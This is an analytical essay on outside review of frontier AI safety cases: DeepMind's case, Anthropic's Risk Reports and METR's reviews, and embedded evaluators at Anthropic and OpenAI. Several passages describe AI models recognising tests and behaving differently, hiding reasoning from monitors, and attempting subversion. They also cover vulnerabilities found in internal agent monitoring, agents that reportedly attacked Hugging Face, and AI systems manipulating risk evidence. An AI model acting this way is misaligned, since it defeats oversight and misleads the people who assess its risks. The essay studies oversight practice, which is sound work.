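With this material, reviewers might also finish in time to affect a decision. Barrett and colleagues published their review 11 months after the safety case. By then, the four months that DeepMind had allowed for successors had long passed, and Gemini 3 Pro was already out.

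### How far to trust the review

The biggest uncertainty is whether DeepMind used the safety case to decide anything. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it. But the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, calls the company's approach to misalignment exploratory and sets no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) still uses the word "exploratory" two months later. The reviewers judged the case as if a release depended on it. If it was only a research paper, faulting it for lacking a hazard log is a little harsh, though the faults in its logic would still matter.

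The reviewers also saw only what DeepMind had published, so they can show that the paper doesn't describe the company's oversight, but not that the oversight is poor. DeepMind may have done the threat modelling that is missing from the paper and not published it.

Bloomfield has an interest in Assurance 2.0 looking useful, which is another reason for caution. He helped create the method and co-wrote the guidance that discourages arguments of the form "the model lacks one ability or the other", one of the faults the team found. In 2020 he worked at Adelard, which helped to fund the original paper. Engineers write Assurance 2.0 cases with Adelard's software, according to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024). His interest matters most for the complaints about notation, because readers can check the more serious findings, such as the nine near-identical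 tests, without accepting the method.

The method's own measure of evidence also limits what we can learn about Gemini from the review. Barrett and colleagues accept that the gaps reflect the state of the whole field. If almost any AI safety case written in 2025 would have failed the review, this one would probably have failed whether the model was dangerous or harmless, so the failure is weak evidence of danger. The reviewers are careful not to claim that severe harm will happen.

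DeepMind does not appear to have replied publicly to the review. The April 2026 version of its framework lists a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness, so the company still considers these abilities important. Nothing suggests that the review prompted this change.

### The criticism from safety engineering

A month before the review, Feakins and colleagues published a broader critique of AI safety cases, in which they criticized developers for basing their arguments on tests at the end of development. DeepMind's case is a clear example. They also point out that AI researchers justify using safety cases by citing their record in aviation and nuclear power. If the researchers then leave out the methods those industries use, that record is no longer a reason to expect safety cases to work for AI.

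Feakins and colleagues want evidence about the organisation, as sought in the third counter-case. They criticise a paper by Hilton and colleagues for implying that arguments about a company's culture matter only for less capable systems. They think a well-run company matters even more when the model is more capable and opaque. That seems right, because tests are least reliable when the model is capable enough to tell it is being tested. Their paper and the one containing the counter-case draw on the same engineering tradition, so their agreement counts for less than if they had started from different traditions.

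Feakins and colleagues sketch an alternative that covers two hazards, deceptive AI and help with weapons of mass destruction. For each, the developer must show what it did during development, at release and afterwards. They take the evidence from published research instead of a real company's records, so nobody knows yet whether a developer could complete it. They admit that the usual calculation, probability times severity, fails when the possible harm is human extinction, because even a negligible probability then seems to give an infinite risk. The British rule of reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable avoids this problem but still requires someone to judge what is reasonable.

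Their approach would also change when the reviewer is needed. Barrett and colleagues could criticise only a model that DeepMind had already trained, and they leave open whether reviewers should join earlier. A reviewer who advises on the training run might prevent a problem, but would lack technical independence when judging the safety case. A company could use separate teams to advise and review, if it can find enough qualified people.

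## Anthropic's Risk Reports: who drafts, reviews and approves them

Anthropic shows outside reviewers the private version of its Risk Report, its nearest equivalent to a safety case, and sometimes changes the report in response. Barrett and colleagues, by contrast, had to judge DeepMind's safety case almost entirely from what the company had published. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, sets out who writes and approves Risk Reports. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Cotra (2026) still called it the latest on 6 November in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

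A Risk Report does most of what a safety case does. It describes how Anthropic's models could cause a catastrophe, what tests show about their abilities and behaviour, which safeguards are in place, and how much risk remains. The authors have to explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk, but they don't have to show that it is below a fixed level. Anthropic also promises to admit when it thinks a model's risks are significant in absolute terms. A report could therefore conclude that a model is dangerous but that the company should still release it.

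### From draft to approval

Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and write the report. Other employees then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence, and the company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a trial run, names its writers and the two employees who reviewed it.

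The report and the internal criticism of it go to the chief executive (CEO) and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for developing or releasing models. They then send the report, the criticism and their decision to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the Trust elects a majority of the board and that its trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock.

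Sending colleagues' criticism along with the report is a good rule, because the directors and trustees should see objections even when Anthropic's authors reject them. BAE, by contrast, handed over the Nimrod safety case without telling the customer how many hazards were still open.

Normally the board and the Trust only receive the decision, but both must approve the report when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This is the argument that a company's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. For example, if Anthropic found that a new model could help someone make a weapon, but three rivals already sold models that were just as helpful, it could argue that its release would hardly change the risk. If it also judged the risk from the whole industry to be high, the report would have to compare Anthropic's safeguards with its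 competitors' and describe what the company had done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

A stricter rule makes sense because every company can use this argument at once, each pointing to the others. The rule's weak point is the phrase "major role". The RSO, who is one of the two ordinary approvers, decides how to interpret the policy and so may decide whether anyone else needs to approve.

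The policy has no responsibility matrix. The following table is a reconstruction from its text, in RACI's letters.

| Task | Expert authors | Staff critics | RSO | CEO | Board | Trust | Outside reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks and write the report | R | – | A | – | – | – | – |
| Criticise the draft | C | R | A | – | – | – | C |
| Approve the report in ordinary cases | C | C | A, R | A, R | I | I | C |
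| Approve it when marginal risk plays a major role | C | C | A, R | A, R | A | A | C |
| Choose who does a formal outside review | – | – | R | – | C | A | – |
| Write the outside review | C | – | I | I | I | I | A, R |

The RSO's entries for drafting, criticism and choosing a reviewer are inferred from the officer's general duty to carry out the policy. The outside reviewer's C entries are correct only if the reviewer's comments arrive in time, which they may not.

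Two people are accountable for an ordinary approval, but Oxford's guide would allow only one. The policy has no rule for what happens if they disagree. If both must agree, either can stop a release, which is safer than letting one overrule the other.

### How often Anthropic must update a report

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models and activities as of a "coverage date", which can be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic added this allowance in July 2026 so that staff would not have to include very recent changes at short notice. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the report published on 14 August covered the period to 15 July, which used the full 30 days allowed.

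A report covers every model the public can use. It also covers internal models whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in an earlier report. At a minimum, these include any model that does large-scale research with full autonomy.

Two events require Anthropic to publish a separate analysis between reports. One is the public release of a model significantly more capable than any whose risks Anthropic has already analysed publicly. The other is a finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any of those models. Anthropic then has 30 days to publish the analysis.

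That deadline runs from the day the company reaches its finding, which may be well after employees start to use the model. Suppose they start on 1 September and the company finds on 20 October that the model is significantly riskier. The analysis is due by 19 November, eleven weeks after first use. If the company never reaches that finding, it does not have to write a separate analysis. When a later report covers such a model, the report must explain how Anthropic decided to start using it and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

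### When an outsider must review the report

Outside review is automatic only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is also "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if someone who reads only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The RSO, the CEO, the board or the Trust can decide that a report is significantly redacted.

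The Trust can also ask for a review of any report or section, which may be public or private. Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers, but only has to consult the board. According to Anthropic's log of policy changes, the Trust gained both powers on 29 April 2026. They make Anthropic less free to pick a friendly reviewer than Gujarat's factories were, although the company still proposes the reviewers.

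Reviewers need significant experience with tests for dangerous abilities and tendencies, and should know how such tests can mislead. They should also have reasons to be candid. The policy rules out, for example, teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and anyone above them in the organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. None of these people may have a partner, relative or housemate at the company.

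The rule on personal ties is stricter than any rule in IEC 61508 or ISO 26262 about who may review. The example about revenue is much looser, and would not have ruled out QinetiQ, which had customers besides the Ministry of Defence. The policy also leaves open whether Anthropic may pay for a review.

Formal reviewers get a nearly complete report, because Anthropic may remove only what it must to obey the law or keep its legal rights. Anthropic can split the sections among several reviewers. They comment on the evidence and reasoning, explain where they disagree, and discuss possible ways to reduce risk. They also comment on whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. They must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

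The outside review may come too late to affect the decision to approve the report. The board and the Trust normally receive the report after the executives have approved it. Anthropic sends it to the outside reviewer within a week of sending it to them, and asks the reviewer for public comments within 30 days, so the review can arrive more than five weeks after the decision. Anthropic wants the outside review to come before the board's and may later require this. Until then, the reviewer can still embarrass the company or influence its next decision.

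### METR's five reviews

The main outside reviewer so far is METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier AI models. None of its five reviews fell under the automatic rule, because Anthropic had not yet concluded that its models had crossed the research threshold. METR's access and terms varied a good deal between reviews.

| Review | Subject | What METR saw | Anthropic's rights over publication |
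|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot report on the models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal review, test data, written answers, one staff interview | To check the text for confidential information |
| March 2026 | Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | To redact or veto |
| May 2026 | Automated research section of the February report | Internal review, survey questions, signs of acceleration, material from the March review | To redact or veto |
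| October 2026 | Misalignment section of the August report | The internal version of the report | To redact or veto |
| November 2026 | Automated research section of the August report | The private report and extensive other internal data | To redact non-public information |

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) began with a draft that Anthropic shared on 20 August. METR asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions. Several concerned the model's written reasoning, which staff read for signs of bad intentions. This reasoning is less informative if training has rewarded the model for making it look good. Anthropic first answered that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that it might not have been, and revised the report.

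No one could have found this mistake by reading the report, because Anthropic itself didn't know the answer. The mistake is the best evidence in the five reviews that access to staff and internal records makes a difference. METR also tried to check the company's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It completed only one interview before publishing, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

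METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but thought Anthropic was too confident that the model had not recognised its tests as tests and could not hide bad intentions. The published review lists 9 minor and 3 significant issues, down from 17 and 6 in an earlier version. METR calls an issue significant if it creates real doubt about a claim without overturning the main conclusion. Anthropic asked for no changes to the review.

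**March 2026.** The next report covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but raised two major objections. The first was that the model might behave well in tests because it recognised them, and that METR knew of misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. The second was that Anthropic had little evidence of the limits of what the model could do on its own, apart from a survey of 16 employees. METR judged the five redactions in the public report reasonable, and reworded one minor point in its review to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model.

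METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. According to Anthropic's log, the company published the report on 10 February, and METR's official review began the next day. Some of the evidence that convinced METR therefore did not exist when Anthropic released the model. This later evidence helps in judging whether the conclusion was true, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had good enough reasons for it at the time.

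**May 2026.** That survey was also the main evidence in the automated research section of the February Risk Report. Anthropic had asked the 16 employees whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest answer employees could give was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The survey would therefore have shown the same unanimous "no" if all 16 had put the chance at 40%.

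Five people had given higher answers at first, and Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify. METR had no reason to think that anyone had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted this person as a "no". METR had repeated this mistake in the first outside review, in March, when it wrote that all five changed their answers to negative ones. It found the mistake in the second review because it asked for more detail.

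METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up research without replacing every researcher, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

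**October 2026.** In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the report's section on this risk for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from the internal report. Anthropic made no redactions. After Anthropic commented, the reviewers made small changes to their wording and methods but none to their conclusions. They could test the argument this way, but they were much less likely to uncover a false assumption like the one about training pressure.

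METR had far more access for its last review, which was part of a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its own early warning threshold by then.

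Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this review, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its own findings depended on it. This improves on the earlier veto, which METR had wanted to end since at least March. Redaction can still leave readers with little to check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

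### What changed between the paired reviews

METR published two reviews in March and two in May. Each time, one review judged the report as METR first received it, and the other judged a revised version. METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones between the March reviews, and one significant issue and one minor one between the May reviews.

Anthropic could fix most of these faults by editing. In March, for example, METR had asked for a clearer account of the abilities a model would need to commit sabotage. In May, METR dropped its complaints about the miscounted survey answer and about Anthropic leaving the word "modest" out of its description of the question. METR kept the objections that called for new experiments or a new survey, such as the survey having only 16 respondents and the uncertainty about whether a model had recognised its tests.

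The number of issues a company resolves is therefore a poor measure of how much safer its case has become. The later reviews can also make the company look better than it should. In its original May review, METR (2026) raised a significant issue with how Anthropic presented its evidence. The updated review lists none under that heading and describes the miscount in full only in an appendix. METR sensibly tells readers to rely on the original, as it did for the March pair (METR, 2026).

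Another weakness of the updated May review is that METR gave its opinion on a document that did not yet exist, based on changes it expected Anthropic to make. This was a reasonable way to save time, and METR promised a further review if the public report turned out materially different.

Publishing both versions helps when a reviewer also gives advice, because the first review of each pair shows readers what METR thought before the company adopted any of its advice.

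### What follows from the statement of 10 November

Anthropic's models meet its research threshold if they can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. The second condition requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice its former rate, to find it plausible that automated research is a substantial cause, and to think that the trend will probably lead to even faster progress.

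"Twice the rate" here means two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, effective computing (more computing power combined with better algorithms) normally grows 9-fold in a year, so at twice the rate it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The private report's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 would multiply effective computing by about 76 and a factor of 2 by 81, a difference that nobody could measure reliably.

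In early November, Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from METR's published findings that Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to state that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The policy allows this because it counts an expected doubling the same as an observed one.

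The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027, and outside review of it should become mandatory if the public version is significantly redacted. The differences between the two August versions suggest that the redactions will be significant, although Anthropic could avoid the requirement by publishing enough for readers to judge its conclusions.

Anthropic might also argue that the rule doesn't yet apply. Only a model can be "highly capable" under the policy, and the company based its statement on future models. That reading would be strained, because the acceleration half of the threshold measures the pace of research, not the ability of any single model. The Trust could end the argument by requesting a review.

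The statement does not require Anthropic to stop training or releasing models. But if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it must delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must match their overall safety. Otherwise it may continue. Anthropic argues that if only the careful companies stopped, the least careful would set the pace. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition applies, so these commitments may rarely apply in practice.

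The statement does not reopen the August report or start the 30-day period for a separate analysis, unless the company also finds that a particular internal model is significantly riskier.

Authorship matters more at this level. Anthropic warns in the policy that such AI systems might do much of the research behind a risk assessment, and might be able to manipulate the evidence. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August already includes a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment". A model may well notice errors that people miss, but it is not independent of the company that trained it or of the subject of the report. An outside reviewer of Anthropic's next report should ask the company to disclose its use of AI, as Britain's nuclear regulator expects plant owners to do.

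### Whether the executives have enough checks on them

The CEO approves Risk Reports but is also responsible for the company's revenue, which a delayed model can greatly reduce. The RSO is supposed to balance this commercial pressure, but the role combines jobs that fit together awkwardly: approving decisions under the policy, interpreting it, proposing changes to it and receiving complaints that the company has broken it. The policy gives the RSO no protection against dismissal, although it protects employees who report violations.

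There are good reasons for the policy to have the CEO sign. The signature shows who accepted the risk, much as Haddon-Cave wanted for military aircraft, and the CEO can stop a release, which a less powerful official might fail to do.

Anthropic's other employees provide some of the missing independence. At least 200 receive the full report, and all staff with regular clearance receive one with few redactions. Until July, the policy promised the full report to everyone with regular clearance. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information as reasons for the change. Staff can report violations anonymously and choose a recipient other than the RSO. Complaints about the RSO can go to a member of the board, which also gets quarterly updates on all reports. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns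 in public.

Two hundred informed readers are harder to mislead than one adviser who doesn't open the file, but they work for the company and can only object. Employees who had both versions of the August report could have noticed that the public one sounded more certain about the pace of research. If any complained, it did not change what Anthropic published.

The Trust is more independent, and it has real power because it can replace directors. For an ordinary report, however, it learns of the decision afterwards and cannot veto it. It can order a review, but replacing directors is a clumsy way to object to a single passage, such as a paragraph about biological weapons. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Like TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo, this check does not assess whether the decisions were right.

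The system has produced some uncomfortable disclosures. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) was sceptical of the reports at first but credits Anthropic with revealing alarming facts that it did not have to disclose. One was that filters meant to stop models from helping to make biological weapons had not run on 133 million contractor chats. The Next Web dates the gap from May 2025 to April 2026, so it was still open when Anthropic published its February report. METR had reviewed only that report's section on automated research, not its two sections on chemical and biological weapons. Its review gives no assurance about those sections, but a reader who sees METR's name may not realise this.

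The most serious flaw is that Anthropic itself decides whether its models have crossed the threshold that makes outside review mandatory. ISO 26262 avoids this problem by requiring its most independent grade of review for every hazard analysis. Anthropic concluded in August that its models were below the threshold, but METR later found it plausible that they were not. METR could reach that view only because Anthropic had voluntarily let it carry out a review.

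Anthropic could fix this by having an outsider review the threshold decision in every report before the executives approve the report. That would be less work than reviewing a whole report, which matters because few people are qualified to be reviewers.

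## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators work for another organisation but can use some of the tools, records and contacts that an AI company's own safety researchers use. For most of its reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports, METR worked from documents and from answers the company chose to give. Since October 2026, six METR employees have used Anthropic's equipment and office space. In November, OpenAI announced a more limited scheme with four organisations.

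An embedded evaluator may review a safety case but doesn't write or approve it. An evaluator with good access can learn of a bad result that the company left out of its evidence. But the evaluator may be less independent, because the company grants the access and people who share an office tend to become friends.

### Why tests of a finished model fall short

Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this is inadequate. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and a misaligned model could do harm in that time, for example by tampering with its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Finally, a model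 may recognise a test and behave differently.

In the invented example of the AI assistant, a laboratory with only the finished model could test the capability claim, but it couldn't discover that staff had been using a more capable version for three months or that nobody had been monitoring it.

Apollo, a safety lab that specialises in scheming, also cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's autonomous agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Apollo argues that tests of a final model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. This is a good argument for earlier access, but it doesn't show that an embedded evaluator would have prevented the attack. OpenAI's own staff had more access than any outsider and didn't prevent it.

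Two short visits provide better evidence. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks stress-testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar result from a three-week visit to OpenAI by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety group. Evidently, one or two outsiders with good access can find faults that a company's own engineers have missed.

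### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. So that others could check whether companies kept such a promise, he proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei wants evaluators to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and the process that trains them. He committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators whatever its competitors did.

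OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same kind of access. The blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) dates this pledge to 12 September as well.

Companies also made a promise to the US government in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord as a pledge by its signatories to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could satisfy that wording by asking an outsider to comment on one document, whereas Amodei and Altman had promised access close to an employee's.

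### METR's terms at Anthropic

Anthropic announced METR's new access on 15 October. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report that quotes the announcement at length, describes the main terms. The six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

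METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. These terms are clearly better than those for the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which appeared five days after the announcement but under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication.

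METR doesn't take cash from AI companies for this work, according to Gyges. METR acknowledges on its website that companies have given it access and tokens, the units of text in which they measure and sell use of their models.

Anthropic also uses evaluators who are less independent. It is paying the consulting firm Accenture to test its newest models and their safeguards from inside Anthropic, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better but that neither exists yet.

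Accenture's conflict of interest goes beyond its fee. It is also the largest customer for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which makes it a second-party reviewer in ISO/IEC's terms. Customers often make good inspectors because they suffer from a product's faults. But a harsh report on Claude could embarrass Accenture, a consulting firm that has built so much of its own work around Claude.

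### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The details in this table come from that announcement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, and from the assessors' own announcements.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, including unreleased ones; training data and records; flagged behaviour; some researchers |
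| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), including failures that OpenAI's tests may have missed | Saved versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and gaming of the training reward | A handful of models, their raw written reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
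| Goodfire | How to monitor and debug training by analysing the inside of a model | Model internals |

The first three are reviewers in the ordinary sense. Goodfire is closer to an adviser, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make improvements. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement resembles contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's work may be very useful, but a safety case shouldn't count it as independent review.

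Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will work there for six weeks from early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI pays for computing.

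OpenAI may ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is the most damaging restriction, because danger from internal use was one of the main reasons for putting evaluators inside companies. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which sits above the executives, but not to the public.

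### Talking to employees

Altman's pledge and the pilot differ most in whom the assessors may talk to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's Slack, where staff discuss their work.

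Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. "Attestation" here means that the company confirms a fact, not that an expert vouches for a claim.

Suppose an engineer wants to tell Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. If OpenAI hasn't approved the engineer in advance, Apollo must involve the company before they talk, so an engineer who fears retaliation may say nothing. If the engineer does talk, Apollo can ask OpenAI to confirm the story or look for the gap in the monitoring records. If OpenAI refuses and Apollo can't find the records, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to provide an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers might still not learn that a week of monitoring was missing.

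Some of these limits have reasons behind them. Employees can be mistaken, and a published rumour could mislead readers as badly as a company's silence. Every outside organisation with sensitive access is another target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in August. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Security concerns don't explain why an assessor already working on OpenAI's premises should need permission to talk to an engineer.

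OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment for early 2027. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and thinks it plausibly satisfies the White House Accord, but he says it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. Transluce agrees that its own access falls short of the pledge, calling it "not comparable" to an employee's.

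### METR's assessment of 5 November

Three weeks after Anthropic announced the new access, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had seen the private version of the August Risk Report and extensive other internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research.

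METR could hardly have worked this out from released models, because outsiders can see how quickly a company's products improve but not how much of the improvement comes from AI doing the research rather than from more computing power or staff. The result also bears on whether Anthropic has met the research threshold in its policy, since a doubled rate of progress is one of the conditions. Anthropic stated five days later that it had met the threshold, though the timing doesn't show whether METR's work influenced the statement.

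METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR added a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

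METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, and other experts can't check whether they would have judged differently. If the evidence were simple, such as a count of incidents in a log, readers would need to trust only that METR was honest and had counted correctly.

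The redactions also seem wider than the October announcement suggested. The announcement had promised narrow categories, but for this assessment Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. The terms printed in each report are therefore a better guide than the announcement. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could say that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions.

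Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. Describing exactly how AI speeds up its research could help rivals speed up theirs, and a faster race could increase the danger METR was assessing. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, predicted this difficulty in September, saying redaction would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one" (Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*).

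Anthropic could let a second evaluator examine the unredacted evidence before reading METR's conclusions, then publish whether the two agree. Disagreement would show that the result depended heavily on who interpreted the evidence, though evaluators who agreed could still have misread it in the same way.

### Claims that an evaluator can check

METR researcher Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies, because the companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone can clearly verify or falsify. Without a definite claim to test, even an evaluator with an employee's laptop may produce an interesting report that doesn't settle anything.

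Apollo's pilot comes closer to what she wants. OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz, sets out four claims for Apollo to assess:

- Training did not encourage subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its developers' control.
- Strong tests do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors could detect reasoning behind an attempt at subversion.

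These claims could go straight into a safety case. An assessor could refute some of them with a single example, but confirming them is much harder. For the third claim, if one in every 10,000 transcripts of internal use contained an attempt, Apollo could read 10,000 at random and still have a 37% chance of seeing none. It would need to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

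Those figures are reliable only if the assessors can recognise an attempt, which partly depends on the fourth claim. If a model can hide its reasoning, Apollo may find no attempts in the transcripts whether or not the third claim is true. Treating the two claims as separate reassurances in a safety case would repeat the mistake of relying twice on the same evidence.

The second claim depends on models behaving normally during testing. Krywko reports that Transluce changed only a model's belief about who it was talking to, and found that its answers tended to be more cautious when it believed the person was an AI lab employee. The effects were small on average, but a model could easily mistake an embedded evaluator for an employee. Records of ordinary use avoid this problem, which is a good reason to insist on seeing them.

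*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal for outside audits by Brundage and colleagues, sets out four levels of assurance that can be used to compare such arrangements. They range from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Transluce's six-week arrangement belongs near the bottom. METR's continuing presence at Anthropic could support a higher level, but METR would also need ways to confirm that the company's tools and records were complete. Publishing the level would be more informative than using the phrase "employee-like access", which covers very different terms at Anthropic and OpenAI.

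### Social ties, small teams and borrowed access

The blogger Gyges thinks METR can't meaningfully check Anthropic at all. Gyges' most serious objection is that the two are too close. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant would normally have to step aside from auditing a company after living with or dating someone who works there.

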